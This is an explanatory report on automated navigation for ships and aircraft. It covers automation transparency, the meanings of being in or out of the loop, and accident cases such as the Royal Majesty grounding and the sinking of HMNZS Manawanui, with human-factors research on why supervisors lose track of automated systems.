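# What operators need to know about automated navigation systems, in the loop and out of the loop

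## What do transparency, in the loop and out of the loop mean?

An automated navigation system steers a ship, aircraft or vehicle, or advises the person who steers it. The simplest marine example, the autopilot that holds a compass heading, is about a century old. Newer systems also detect other ships, calculate which pose a risk of collision, and select a turn or a change of speed. Some propose the manoeuvre to an officer and wait for a response, while others carry it out. In both cases a person remains responsible for the ship and has to know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers discuss this need in terms of "transparency" and of being "in" or "out of the loop". Both expressions have more than one meaning, and some of the meanings contradict each other.

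### On the bridge

On a conventional ship, one officer is usually in charge of navigation for a watch of about four hours. The officer looks out of the windows and uses a few instruments. Radar gives the distance and direction of other ships by day or night, and a plotting function follows each echo and calculates its course and speed. An electronic chart shows the ship's own position against the coast, the depths and the planned route. The autopilot moves the rudder to hold a heading or, in more advanced versions, to follow the route on the chart. The officer has to turn the ship to avoid others, because none of this equipment does so.

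Much of the judgement depends on the closest point of approach, the smallest distance there will be between two ships if both hold course and speed. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and a second ship, 4 miles to the north and 4 miles to the east of it, is heading west at the same speed. After twenty minutes each will have travelled 4 miles and they will be in the same place, so the closest point of approach is zero. If the second ship had started one mile farther north, the two would pass about 0.7 miles apart. An officer can often spot the danger by eye, because the other ship gets nearer while its compass bearing hardly changes.

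The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, known as the collision regulations (COLREGs), determine which ship must give way. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other cross, the ship with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way, early and by a clear margin, and should avoid passing ahead of the other. The other ship, called the stand-on ship, must hold its course and speed, which lets the officer of the give-way ship plan around it. In the example, the northbound ship gives way. If its officer turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, the westbound ship will pass ahead at a distance of about 1.5 miles.

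The stand-on duty has limits. The stand-on officer may act once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and must act when the other ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. When fog prevents two ships from seeing each other, neither is the stand-on ship. So even the stand-on officer has to keep working out what the other ship is about to do and, with an automated system on board, what their own ship is about to do.

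### Automation transparency

Automation transparency is the degree to which an operator can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. On the northbound ship, for example, a fully transparent system might show that it is turning to a heading of 030 degrees because it has to give way to a ship on the starboard side that is on a collision course. It might also show that it will hold the new heading until that ship has passed ahead, and then return to the route.

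An operator may be able to answer one of these questions from a display but not the others. An ordinary autopilot panel shows the ordered heading and the rudder angle. It doesn't need to show the reason for the heading, because the officer chose it. When software selects the manoeuvre, the officer needs another way to learn the reason.

Studies of drivers divide explanations in much the same way. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) reviews an experiment by Koo and colleagues with a car that braked automatically for an obstacle. Some drivers got a "how" message (the car is braking), some a "why" message (there is an obstacle ahead), and some both. Drivers who got only the "how" message did not understand what the car was reacting to, so they tried to take back control and drove worse. A later experiment, by Du and colleagues,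 added "what will" messages about the car's next action. It is worth keeping the three questions separate because answering only one of them can mislead.

Transparency can come from what an operator has learned about a system, as well as from a screen. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, describe a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It performs a simple manoeuvre, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. A pilot who has learned this knows what the aircraft will do next without reading anything. More transparency is not always better. Hobbs and Li want designers to limit what such a system explains, because explanations can distract a pilot or lead to too much trust.

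In this report, transparency means that the operator can see into the system. Engineers often use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, for a process so smooth that the user never notices it, such as a mobile phone switching from one mast to another during a call. An autopilot can be transparent in this second sense. As the wind rises, it applies more and more rudder to keep the heading steady, and an officer who watches only the heading has no sign that the rudder is close to its limit. The smoothness is pleasant, but it hides the information that automation transparency is supposed to provide.

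### Situation awareness

Transparency is a property of the system and its display, while situation awareness is something the person has. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1995, dividing it into three levels.

- *Perception* is noticing what is around. The officer of the northbound ship sees an echo on the radar, a little under 6 miles away, on the starboard bow.
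- *Comprehension* is understanding what it means. The officer realises that the other ship is crossing, that the closest point of approach is zero, and that the duty to give way is theirs.
- *Projection* is working out what will happen next. The officer expects a collision in twenty minutes if nobody acts, and expects the other ship to pass safely ahead after a turn to starboard.

Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, apply Endsley's definition to drivers and include the automated system's state and actions in the "situation" a driver should be following. They also hold that a driver must understand how the situation will develop, not just pay attention to it.

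The three levels correspond only loosely to the three transparency questions, although Avetisyan and colleagues did build their explanations on Endsley's scheme. They gave one group of participants only perception-level information, another group comprehension as well, and a third group all three levels. A display might explain a planned turn perfectly while the radar has missed a small wooden fishing boat. The officer would then know all about the system but not that the boat was there.

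Researchers need a way to measure situation awareness that does not depend on how the encounter ends. Critics have pointed out that the concept easily becomes circular when a bad response is both explained by lost awareness and taken as proof of it. A common solution is to freeze a simulation without warning and ask questions. Avetisyan and colleagues stopped videos of an automated drive and asked which road user was in front of the car, what in the scene had called for attention, and what would need attention if the video went on. Three questions in each of six scenarios gave a maximum score of 18. The same technique works in a ship simulator, with questions about bearings and intentions. It lets researchers test whether awareness leads to better decisions.

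### Two meanings of "the loop"

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. An autopilot compares the compass reading with the ordered heading and moves the rudder, the ship turns, the compass reading changes, and the cycle repeats. A helmsman who steers by hand is part of that loop, but is no longer part of it when the autopilot is on. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent, which described a computer directing aircraft while the human controller stood aside.

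Merat and colleagues describe driving as a set of nested loops. The innermost is continuous steering and speed control, over fractions of a second to seconds. The next is planning and carrying out manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the outermost is choosing a route, over minutes to hours. Ship navigation has the same structure over longer timescales, with heading control in the innermost loop, collision avoidance in the middle and voyage planning in the outermost. An officer on a conventional bridge with the autopilot on is out of the innermost loop but still fully occupied in the middle one. The term "out of the loop" is therefore unclear unless the loop is specified, and for automated collision avoidance it refers to the middle loop.

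"In the loop" can describe who must act or approve, but it can also describe whether a person is following events.

Hobbs and Li use the first meaning. In their scheme, a human is in the loop when the system takes no action without that person's approval. This suits decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a trajectory. A human is on the loop when the system acts independently, reports its status and accepts guidance. A human is out of the loop when the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions, for example where regular communication is impossible. The classification does not depend on what the person is paying attention to.

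Merat and colleagues wrote for a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, and report that even these specialists differed fundamentally over what "the loop" was. They settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who monitors while the system drives is on the loop, and one who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. They treat these as levels of engagement along a continuum. For instance, a car that steers itself but passes forces back through the steering wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

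Applied to a ship's officer, the two schemes agree less often than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| What the officer does | Status by who must approve | Status by control and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the traffic, then approves each turn the system proposes | In the loop | On the loop |
| Approves each proposed turn without checking | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Watches the traffic and the system while the system makes its own turns | On the loop | On the loop |
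| Reads a novel while the system makes its own turns and reports them | On the loop | Out of the loop |

The second row is the troublesome one because a company could truthfully advertise that ship as having a human in the loop even though the human would contribute nothing.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of reassurance. They distinguish a control loop from an information loop. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back out to motors or rudders, so by default the action changes. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" means an information loop, in which they hear what is going on but nobody normally expects them to do anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris's 1995 description of the "out-of-the-loop" problem as mainly about information.

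Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems, such as software that helps to sort patients, because the outcome of a decision does not routinely feed back to the source of the information. Their argument is weaker at sea because the control loop is real. When a navigation system orders a turn, the ship moves and the sensors register the change. Their distinction between the control loop and the information loop is still useful for navigation, because a person can leave the control loop and stay in the information loop, or approve every turn without knowing what is happening.

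### Mode and losing track

The clearest remedy is to use different words for the arrangement and for the person's state of mind.

*Mode* here means the working arrangement. In the in-the-loop mode, the operator navigates, or decides on each manoeuvre, with the system's help. This includes using a decision support system, which proposes a manoeuvre and leaves the decision to the operator. In the out-of-the-loop mode, the system navigates, and the operator supervises and steps in when needed. The mode depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. If a system announces a turn and makes it after sixty seconds unless the officer objects, this is the out-of-the-loop mode, even though the officer has a veto. If the ship stays on its old course when the officer doesn't respond, the officer is still deciding, so this is the in-the-loop mode.

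*Losing track* means no longer knowing what the system or the traffic is doing. It can happen in either mode. An officer who approves proposals by habit can lose track while formally making every decision, and a supervisor who studies the radar all night may never lose track. Merat and colleagues call this attentive supervisor "on the loop". In this report's terms, the supervisor is working in the out-of-the-loop mode and has kept track.

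The distinction matters because a company can choose a mode, write it into a procedure and check that the crew follows it, but nobody can establish by procedure that a person is keeping track. Merat and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with highly automated cars, where a manufacturer may deliberately free the driver from monitoring. They suspect that in practice some drivers will still have to monitor to be ready for a request to take control.

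### The four degrees of ship autonomy

Shipping has its own scale, with four degrees of autonomy. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates international shipping, drew it up for a review of its existing conventions. According to *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, by the marine insurer West P&I, the degrees have no mandatory status, and IMO did not mean them as labels for conventional ships in service.

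At degree one, seafarers on board operate and control the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. This is mostly in the loop, although IMO's description allows some operations to run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, and seafarers on board can take over. Degree three is the same, but with no seafarers on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

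These degrees do not form a scale from in the loop to out of the loop. Moving from degree two to degree three changes who is on board but does not specify who decides on each turn. Someone who steers a crewless ship by joystick from a remote operation centre, a control room that is usually ashore, is in the loop, even if they are hundreds of miles from the ship. If the same person lets software on the ship avoid the traffic and only supervises, they are out of the loop. Degree four corresponds to the out-of-the-loop mode as long as somebody is supervising. Without a supervisor, there is no operator, so the question of what the operator can see does not arise.

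A single degree of autonomy also describes a whole ship poorly, because one ship can steer itself in open water, take remote commands near a port and leave its engines to a crew on board. Shipping Australia (2026) notes that IMO's newer, non-mandatory code for autonomous ships describes autonomy by individual function instead of assigning one degree to the whole ship. This is more practical for operators, because steering and collision avoidance can be in different modes, and either can change mode during a watch.

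## Why must operators know what the system is doing and will do next?

Much of the case for transparency comes from accidents. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground while its officers supervised an autopilot following a programmed track. In 2024 the New Zealand naval ship Manawanui hit a reef while an officer was trying to steer it himself. Neither crew knew what the autopilot was doing, although the first was working out of the loop and the second believed it was in the loop. Official investigators reconstructed both accidents in enough detail to compare what each system was doing with what its crew believed.

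### Royal Majesty: 34 hours on the wrong track

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed route and corrected for wind and current, which required a reliable position. The position came from a GPS receiver in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers treated a second receiver, which used the land-based radio system Loran-C, as a backup.

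According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind averaging about 16 knots, the ship drifted west of its track. By the following night, it was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

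The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and showed the letters SOL and DR on a screen three inches high, in characters much smaller than the normal status text. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver that identified itself as GPS to send only satellite positions, and to send blanks or stop updating if it lost them. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any equipment using the data would check whether it was valid. As a result, the map on the console kept showing the ship on its track, without distinguishing satellite positions from estimates.

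The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. They all testified that they had not noticed SOL and DR, although they knew what the letters meant.

They also trusted the autopilot's alarm, which sounded loudly if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. The alarm had worked on earlier voyages, when something briefly disturbed the satellite signal and the map jumped about on the screen. After the cable came loose, however, the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed measurement as the autopilot. The two estimates were almost identical, so the alarm stayed silent.

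By the evening of 10 June there was plenty of evidence outside the automated system that the ship was off course. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, and he didn't think he needed to, because the GPS and the map were consistent with its being the entrance buoy.

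The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket Island that normally can't be seen from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave the cruise ship's true position. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer didn't respond, since that position was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship was.

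He never saw the next buoy in the lanes either, but he told the master that he had because, as he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar at a longer range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded at 22:25. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

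Several ordinary checks would have exposed the error. The Loran-C receiver gave the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate cross-checks, and that such checks should have revealed the discrepancy. The depth alarm was set to zero, as it would be in harbour. At the usual 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. An automatic logger against the back wall of the bridge, which took its course data from the GPS receiver, had been recording wrong courses since the first afternoon, alternating between 197 and 000 degrees while the ship steered about 336.

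### Manawanui: three minutes from the reef

On 5 October 2024, HMNZS Manawanui was surveying uncharted water beside a reef on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, with 75 people on board. The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propeller units that swivel to push the ship in any direction. It followed survey lines, sometimes in autopilot and sometimes under manual control, which the Navy calls "in hand". The officer of the watch was in charge of the ship, and a more senior officer was on the bridge to supervise him.

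The Royal New Zealand Navy's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed what followed from the voyage data recorder, which stored the control settings and the conversation on the bridge. It worked out the ship's steering mode from how the thrusters moved. In autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one steered, whereas in manual control both responded. On this evidence, the ship went back into autopilot at about 18:13, on a heading of 340 degrees, towards land. Two minutes later it was about half a mile from the reef and moving at 6 knots.

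| Time | What the bridge ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | A turn to starboard | The thrusters did not follow and the heading stayed at 340 degrees |
| 18:15:53 | A larger thruster angle and about 75% power | Four seconds later the officer reported "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:16:43 | Both thrusters astern at 80% power | The actual angle differed clearly from the ordered one |
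| 18:17:00 | Full power astern | Both thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead |
| 18:17:59 | A turn, on the commanding officer's order | The ship touched the reef for the first time, at 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Autopilot off | The crew regained full control of the thrusters |

The order to go astern made things worse. The power rose but the direction of thrust did not change, so the ship accelerated towards the reef. Schuler (2025), in *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion*, also explains that the crew were using the thruster controls to change course while the autopilot was still on.

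The crew of HMNZS Manawanui did not realise the ship was still in autopilot and thought the thrusters had failed. This was the central point of the New Zealand Defence Force's first public account, *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The officer of the watch said more than once that the ship was not doing what he wanted. When the commanding officer reached the bridge, he told her that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping. Nearly ten minutes after the ship first grounded, somebody asked about taking it out of "auto", and the crew regained control within seconds. By then the ship was stuck, and it sank the next day.

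The recorder is good evidence of what the thrusters did, but it doesn't show whether the officer looked at the autopilot panel or what he saw there. It therefore can't establish whether a more prominent indicator would have caught his attention. It is clearer that he needed to know why the ordered and actual thruster angles differed, because the difference could mean that a thruster was broken or that the autopilot was controlling it. Showing him the difference would only have confirmed that something was wrong.

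The crew could also have recovered control by following the drill for a thruster failure, which they wrongly thought they had, because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. About a minute before the failed turn, the two officers had been discussing machinery breakdown drills. Nothing on the recording establishes whether this made a breakdown the first explanation to come to mind.

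### Mode error and automation surprise

The usual term for the mistake on Manawanui is "mode error". A mode is an operating setting, such as autopilot or manual steering, and someone makes a mode error by acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. The NTSB gives the example of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The displays for the two settings were almost identical.

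Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation, argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that automation had changed the problem of mode error. With simpler machines, the setting changed only when the operator changed it, and a mode error usually meant doing the wrong thing. Newer cockpit systems could also change their own setting, for example in response to a sensor reading or when the aircraft reached a programmed altitude. Pilots therefore had to keep track of changes they had not made, and they could also err by failing to step in. Sarter and Woods also described "automation surprises", in which a system does something its operators did not expect or fails to do something they did.

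The Royal Majesty accident fits the newer pattern. The GPS receiver changed its own setting, and the officers erred by leaving the ship on autopilot. The Manawanui accident is closer to the older pattern, since the ship had gone into autopilot only about 100 seconds before the officer tried to turn it. He then gave orders that made sense only under manual control.

Some mode errors surprise operators much sooner than others. Manawanui's officers knew within about a minute that the ship was not responding properly, although they misunderstood why. The Royal Majesty's display kept showing its officers what they expected for about 34 hours. A system that fails visibly may therefore be safer than one that still looks normal, if the crew has time to find the cause. Manawanui's crew had three minutes and twelve seconds between the first failed order to turn and the first contact with the reef.

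### What operators use the knowledge for

The most basic reason operators need this knowledge is to detect faults, which requires knowing where the system gets its information as well as what it concludes. The Royal Majesty's officers had a precise latitude and longitude throughout the voyage, but they didn't know that it had stopped coming from satellites. If they had known, they could have gone back to Loran-C and landmarks while they were still hundreds of miles from the shoals.

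Operators also use this knowledge to predict what the system will do next. The cruise ship Viking Sky's near-grounding shows why this matters, although the system involved protected the engines and did not navigate. On 23 March 2019 the ship was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with nearly 1,400 people on board. Diesel generators powered its propulsion motors, and automatic protection stopped a generator if its lubricating oil pressure fell too low. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found in its final report (2024) that the tanks of the running engines held too little oil. As the ship rolled and pitched, the oil pressure fell, the generators shut down and the ship lost propulsion. It came within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored enough power.

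The engines shut down as designed, because an engine without oil pressure soon wrecks itself. But this protection works the same way whether the ship is in a calm harbour or the wind is driving it towards a coast. A crew that can predict the shutdown has reason to treat a low oil level as a danger to the whole ship, and can fill the tanks before the storm or keep farther from land. Learning the reason after the engines stop is much less useful, because the ship is already drifting.

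Deciding whether to intervene is a separate matter, as is knowing how. The Royal Majesty's second officer took manual control as soon as the ship veered, and the steering worked, but he did not know where he was, so he had no good basis for choosing a direction. Manawanui's officer knew that he had to turn away from the reef and decided to do so in time, but he did not know that he had to switch off the autopilot first.

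Finally, people are accountable for what the system does. A ship's master, for example, is legally responsible for the ship's safety but often depends on other people's accounts of what the automation is doing. The Royal Majesty's master repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge and asked whether his officers had seen the buoys. He received one mistaken answer and one false one. The NTSB accepted that the second officer had grossly misled him, but it also criticised the master for relying on checks that did not allow for the limits of the equipment.

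Manawanui's commanding officer had even less chance to form her own view. She arrived on the bridge 39 seconds before the first contact, and what she heard there suggested a loss of propulsion control. The Royal New Zealand Navy's Court later found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. Without the recorder, the crew might have sincerely continued to blame the thrusters. Knowing who or what had control is therefore necessary to judge the crew fairly, as well as to steer the ship.

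### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the psychologist Donald Norman argued that accidents like these result from poor feedback, not from too much automation on ships and aircraft. In his view, automation had become capable enough to take over work from people but could not deal with every abnormal situation, and it did not give people the information they would need when it reached its limits.

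One of Norman's examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which hid the growing problem from the crew until the aircraft went out of control. Norman argued that a human co-pilot making the same corrections would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more of them, and the captain could have looked for the cause. The NTSB's Royal Majesty report cites the same accident as a case of pilots failing to monitor their instruments. Both descriptions are fair, but Norman's leads to a redesign of the autopilot, while the NTSB's leads to better training and stricter procedures.

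The Royal Majesty case strongly supports Norman's argument. A critical change produced one second of chirping in another room and some tiny letters, while the large map on the console stayed the same. The NTSB judged that a connected external alarm, or one that the officers had to silence, would have alerted them to the fault shortly after they left Bermuda, more than a day before the ship reached the shoals. It also wanted the autopilot to compare GPS with Loran-C and warn of any large difference. That warning would probably have come later, as the ship approached the shoals and the two positions were far apart.

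Alarms can create their own problems, though. Norman wanted systems to keep people informed continuously and unobtrusively, as a colleague would, rather than simply to have more alarms. The Royal Majesty's crew had seen SOL and DR during many brief interruptions of the satellite signal, and the NTSB thought they might have learned to pay little attention to the letters. They had also come to depend on the position alarm. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry used for when people start to rely on a backup warning instead of checking the main indicator. A louder GPS alarm would have alerted the crew to this fault, but it might also have encouraged them to check even less.

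A more basic objection is that supervision itself may make people less attentive, however good the display is. The NTSB described the Royal Majesty's watch officers as passive monitors, out of the control loop, and noted that STN Atlas's own manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. Those officers had both a passive role and a poor display, so we can't tell from that case which mattered more. On the Manawanui, the officer was giving orders every few seconds and still did not know which setting the ship was in, so a passive role isn't necessary for this kind of failure.

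Norman's argument is weaker when people received information but did not use it. It explains the first day of the Royal Majesty's voyage better than the last two hours, when the second officer received reports of strange lights and failed to find a buoy. These were good reasons to check the ship's position, but he ignored them and gave the master a false report. Better feedback from the GPS receiver would have made these clues unnecessary. The NTSB divided the probable cause among the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's inadequate training, the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act.

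Manawanui had similar problems, many of which began before that evening. An alarm from the electronic chart system started to sound more than two and a half minutes before the first contact, and nobody on the recording mentions it. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, including training, supervision, haste and poor leadership. The Court found that neither the commanding officer nor the supervising officer held the required certification for that ship. The officer of the watch did, but the Court decided that he had not been eligible because he had not completed the necessary courses. The person planning the survey was doing that job for the first time and was not qualified. The crew had not loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart.

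A prominent autopilot warning might still have saved the ship that evening, but it would not have given the crew a good survey plan or more distance from the reef. On Viking Sky, no bridge display could have made up for the missing oil.

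## Why do people lose track of a system they only supervise?

The Royal Majesty accident combined the effects of a passive role with those of a poor display. Researchers can separate them in a laboratory by giving two groups the same task and changing only who is in control. They have run such experiments since the 1970s, and in most of them the people who only watched were slower to notice a fault, or slower to act once they had to take over. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and about whether it also happens to experienced crews in realistic surroundings. The cause matters to designers because a better display would remove only some of the possible causes.

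### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. Usually the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to do.

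Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An officer's watch lasts four hours. An alarm can alert the officer to a fault, but someone still has to notice when the alarm itself isn't working. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted an alarm that could not detect the fault in their ship's navigation system.

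Taking over is also hard because a supervisor may lack a current picture of the process, which someone controlling it builds up from recent decisions. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and may also be out of practice. Since automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, stepping in can also demand more skill than ordinary operation did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

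Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do it faster, the person can't redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An officer is in this position when approving a turn that software has plotted around a dozen ships. Bainbridge argued from earlier research and experience in industry, and did not measure the size of any of these effects.

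### Attention, understanding and feedback

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. The problem is that people who have been working with automation are worse at taking over when it fails than people who were in control all along. They may be slow to detect the failure or slow to understand what state the system is in, which Endsley lists separately in her slides on the subject. Endsley and Kiris attributed the problem to lost manual skill and lost situation awareness. They proposed three mechanisms for the loss of awareness: falling vigilance and complacency, a change from active to passive processing, and changed feedback.

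Operators become less vigilant when they wait a long time for something rare. They can also become complacent, checking a system too little because it has worked well so far. Gouraud (2017) explains how complacency can lead to inattention. Operators who feel that a reliable system hardly needs them put less effort into monitoring it, and their minds wander, often without their noticing.

Complacency is difficult to judge from outside. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), by the research organisation MITRE, quotes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System's definition, which requires an "unjustified assumption" that the system is in a satisfactory state. An officer who checks a dependable autopilot every ten minutes instead of every two may be sensibly using the time to watch traffic, but the same habit looks complacent after an accident.

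Passive processing means taking in information without working with it. An officer who has to choose a turn compares bearings and works out where each option would lead. If the system chooses, the officer can read the same bearings without doing this work, and will probably understand and remember less. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews some evidence for this from air traffic controllers. Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft in recorded traffic that they only watched. Willems and Truitt found that passive controllers were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and remembered less of it as it became heavier. These were professionals, so inexperience doesn't explain the results. However, controllers may try less hard with a recording, because nothing they do can affect it.

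Automation also takes away feedback that operators got from doing the job by hand. For example, it can hide the extra rudder needed in a rising wind, or the failing engine on the Boeing 747 that Norman describes.

Changed feedback is the easiest problem to fix with a display, which can show the rudder angle, the source of a position, or anything else the automation has hidden. A display helps less with falling vigilance, because officers who are given an alarm may come to rely on it. Passive processing is the hardest to fix this way, since the officer may already have read everything on the display. A designer would have to change the task, for instance by asking the officer to choose a manoeuvre before the system shows its own.

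Some researchers have proposed another cause, the loss of the "sense of agency". *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* defines this sense as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world, and links it to feelings of responsibility. If this is right, a display could keep supervisors fully informed and they might still not feel responsible for the outcome.

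### An expert system that failed

Endsley and Kiris tested their explanation with a car navigation task. Participants made decisions about a journey, and an expert system (a program that applies stored knowledge to a problem) either advised them or made the decisions itself. The experiment had five levels of control.

| Level | What the expert system did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
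| Manual | Nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Decided and acted |
| Consensual | Decided, then acted if the participant agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored | Decided and acted unless the participant objected | Could veto |
| Full automation | Decided and acted | Watched |

At the consensual level, the system acted only with the participant's agreement, so the participant was still in the loop. At the monitored level, the system acted unless the participant vetoed its decision, which is usually called being "on the loop". The participant was out of the loop in the strict sense only under full automation, when they could do nothing but watch. The broader term "out-of-the-loop mode" covers both the monitored level and full automation, since in both the system acts if the person does nothing.

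The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than those who had made their own decisions throughout. They also had less situation awareness, because they still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what the facts meant for the journey. Intermediate levels of control reduced the loss, and *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of research on automated flight decks, cites this result as a reason to avoid full automation.

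Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If the participants had simply stopped paying attention, they should have missed the facts as well. Putting more data on the bridge may therefore not solve the problem. However, the study used a laboratory task with no traffic and no danger, which was closer to voyage planning than to avoiding a collision.

A later experiment tested which part of the job people needed to keep. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) divided the job further, into monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each part went to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations from manual control to full automation. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. There were too many to catch them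 all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control went back to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked questions about the situation.

While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise strategies, and Kaber and Endsley suspected that this overloaded them. An officer who has to consider a list of proposed manoeuvres as well as the traffic might have the same difficulty.

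*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of the experiment, reports that students recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been doing the implementing. Automating that part had helped most while the system worked, but losing it did the most harm afterwards. Awareness was higher when the computer selected the options, so good awareness didn't guarantee a good recovery. Control came back to the students automatically, so the experiment measured only how well they resumed the task, not whether they would have noticed the failure.

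### The missing command

In 1982, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens tested how well people notice faults. Participants either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it, and had to report when the cursor began to respond differently to its controls. The people steering detected these changes faster and more accurately. Those who had practised steering before they switched to monitoring also did better at monitoring than people who had only ever monitored. This is a good reason to give supervisors practice at ship handling, even if their job will seldom require it.

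Controlling a system by hand doesn't always help operators keep track of it. In a simulator study of instrument landings, Ephrath and Curry (1977) found that pilots were better at noticing failures when the autopilot was flying, probably because flying by hand left them little attention to spare.

Where steering does help, it may be partly because people know what command they have just given. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie explain in *Embodied Supervision* (2024) that the brain keeps a copy of the commands it sends to the muscles, and that the body senses where the hand has moved. A driver can therefore predict how the car should respond and will notice if it doesn't, much as Manawanui's officer did. This is also why passengers get carsick more often than drivers, who can anticipate each movement. A supervisor normally sees only the effect of a command from somebody or something else, and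 has no such prediction to compare it with.

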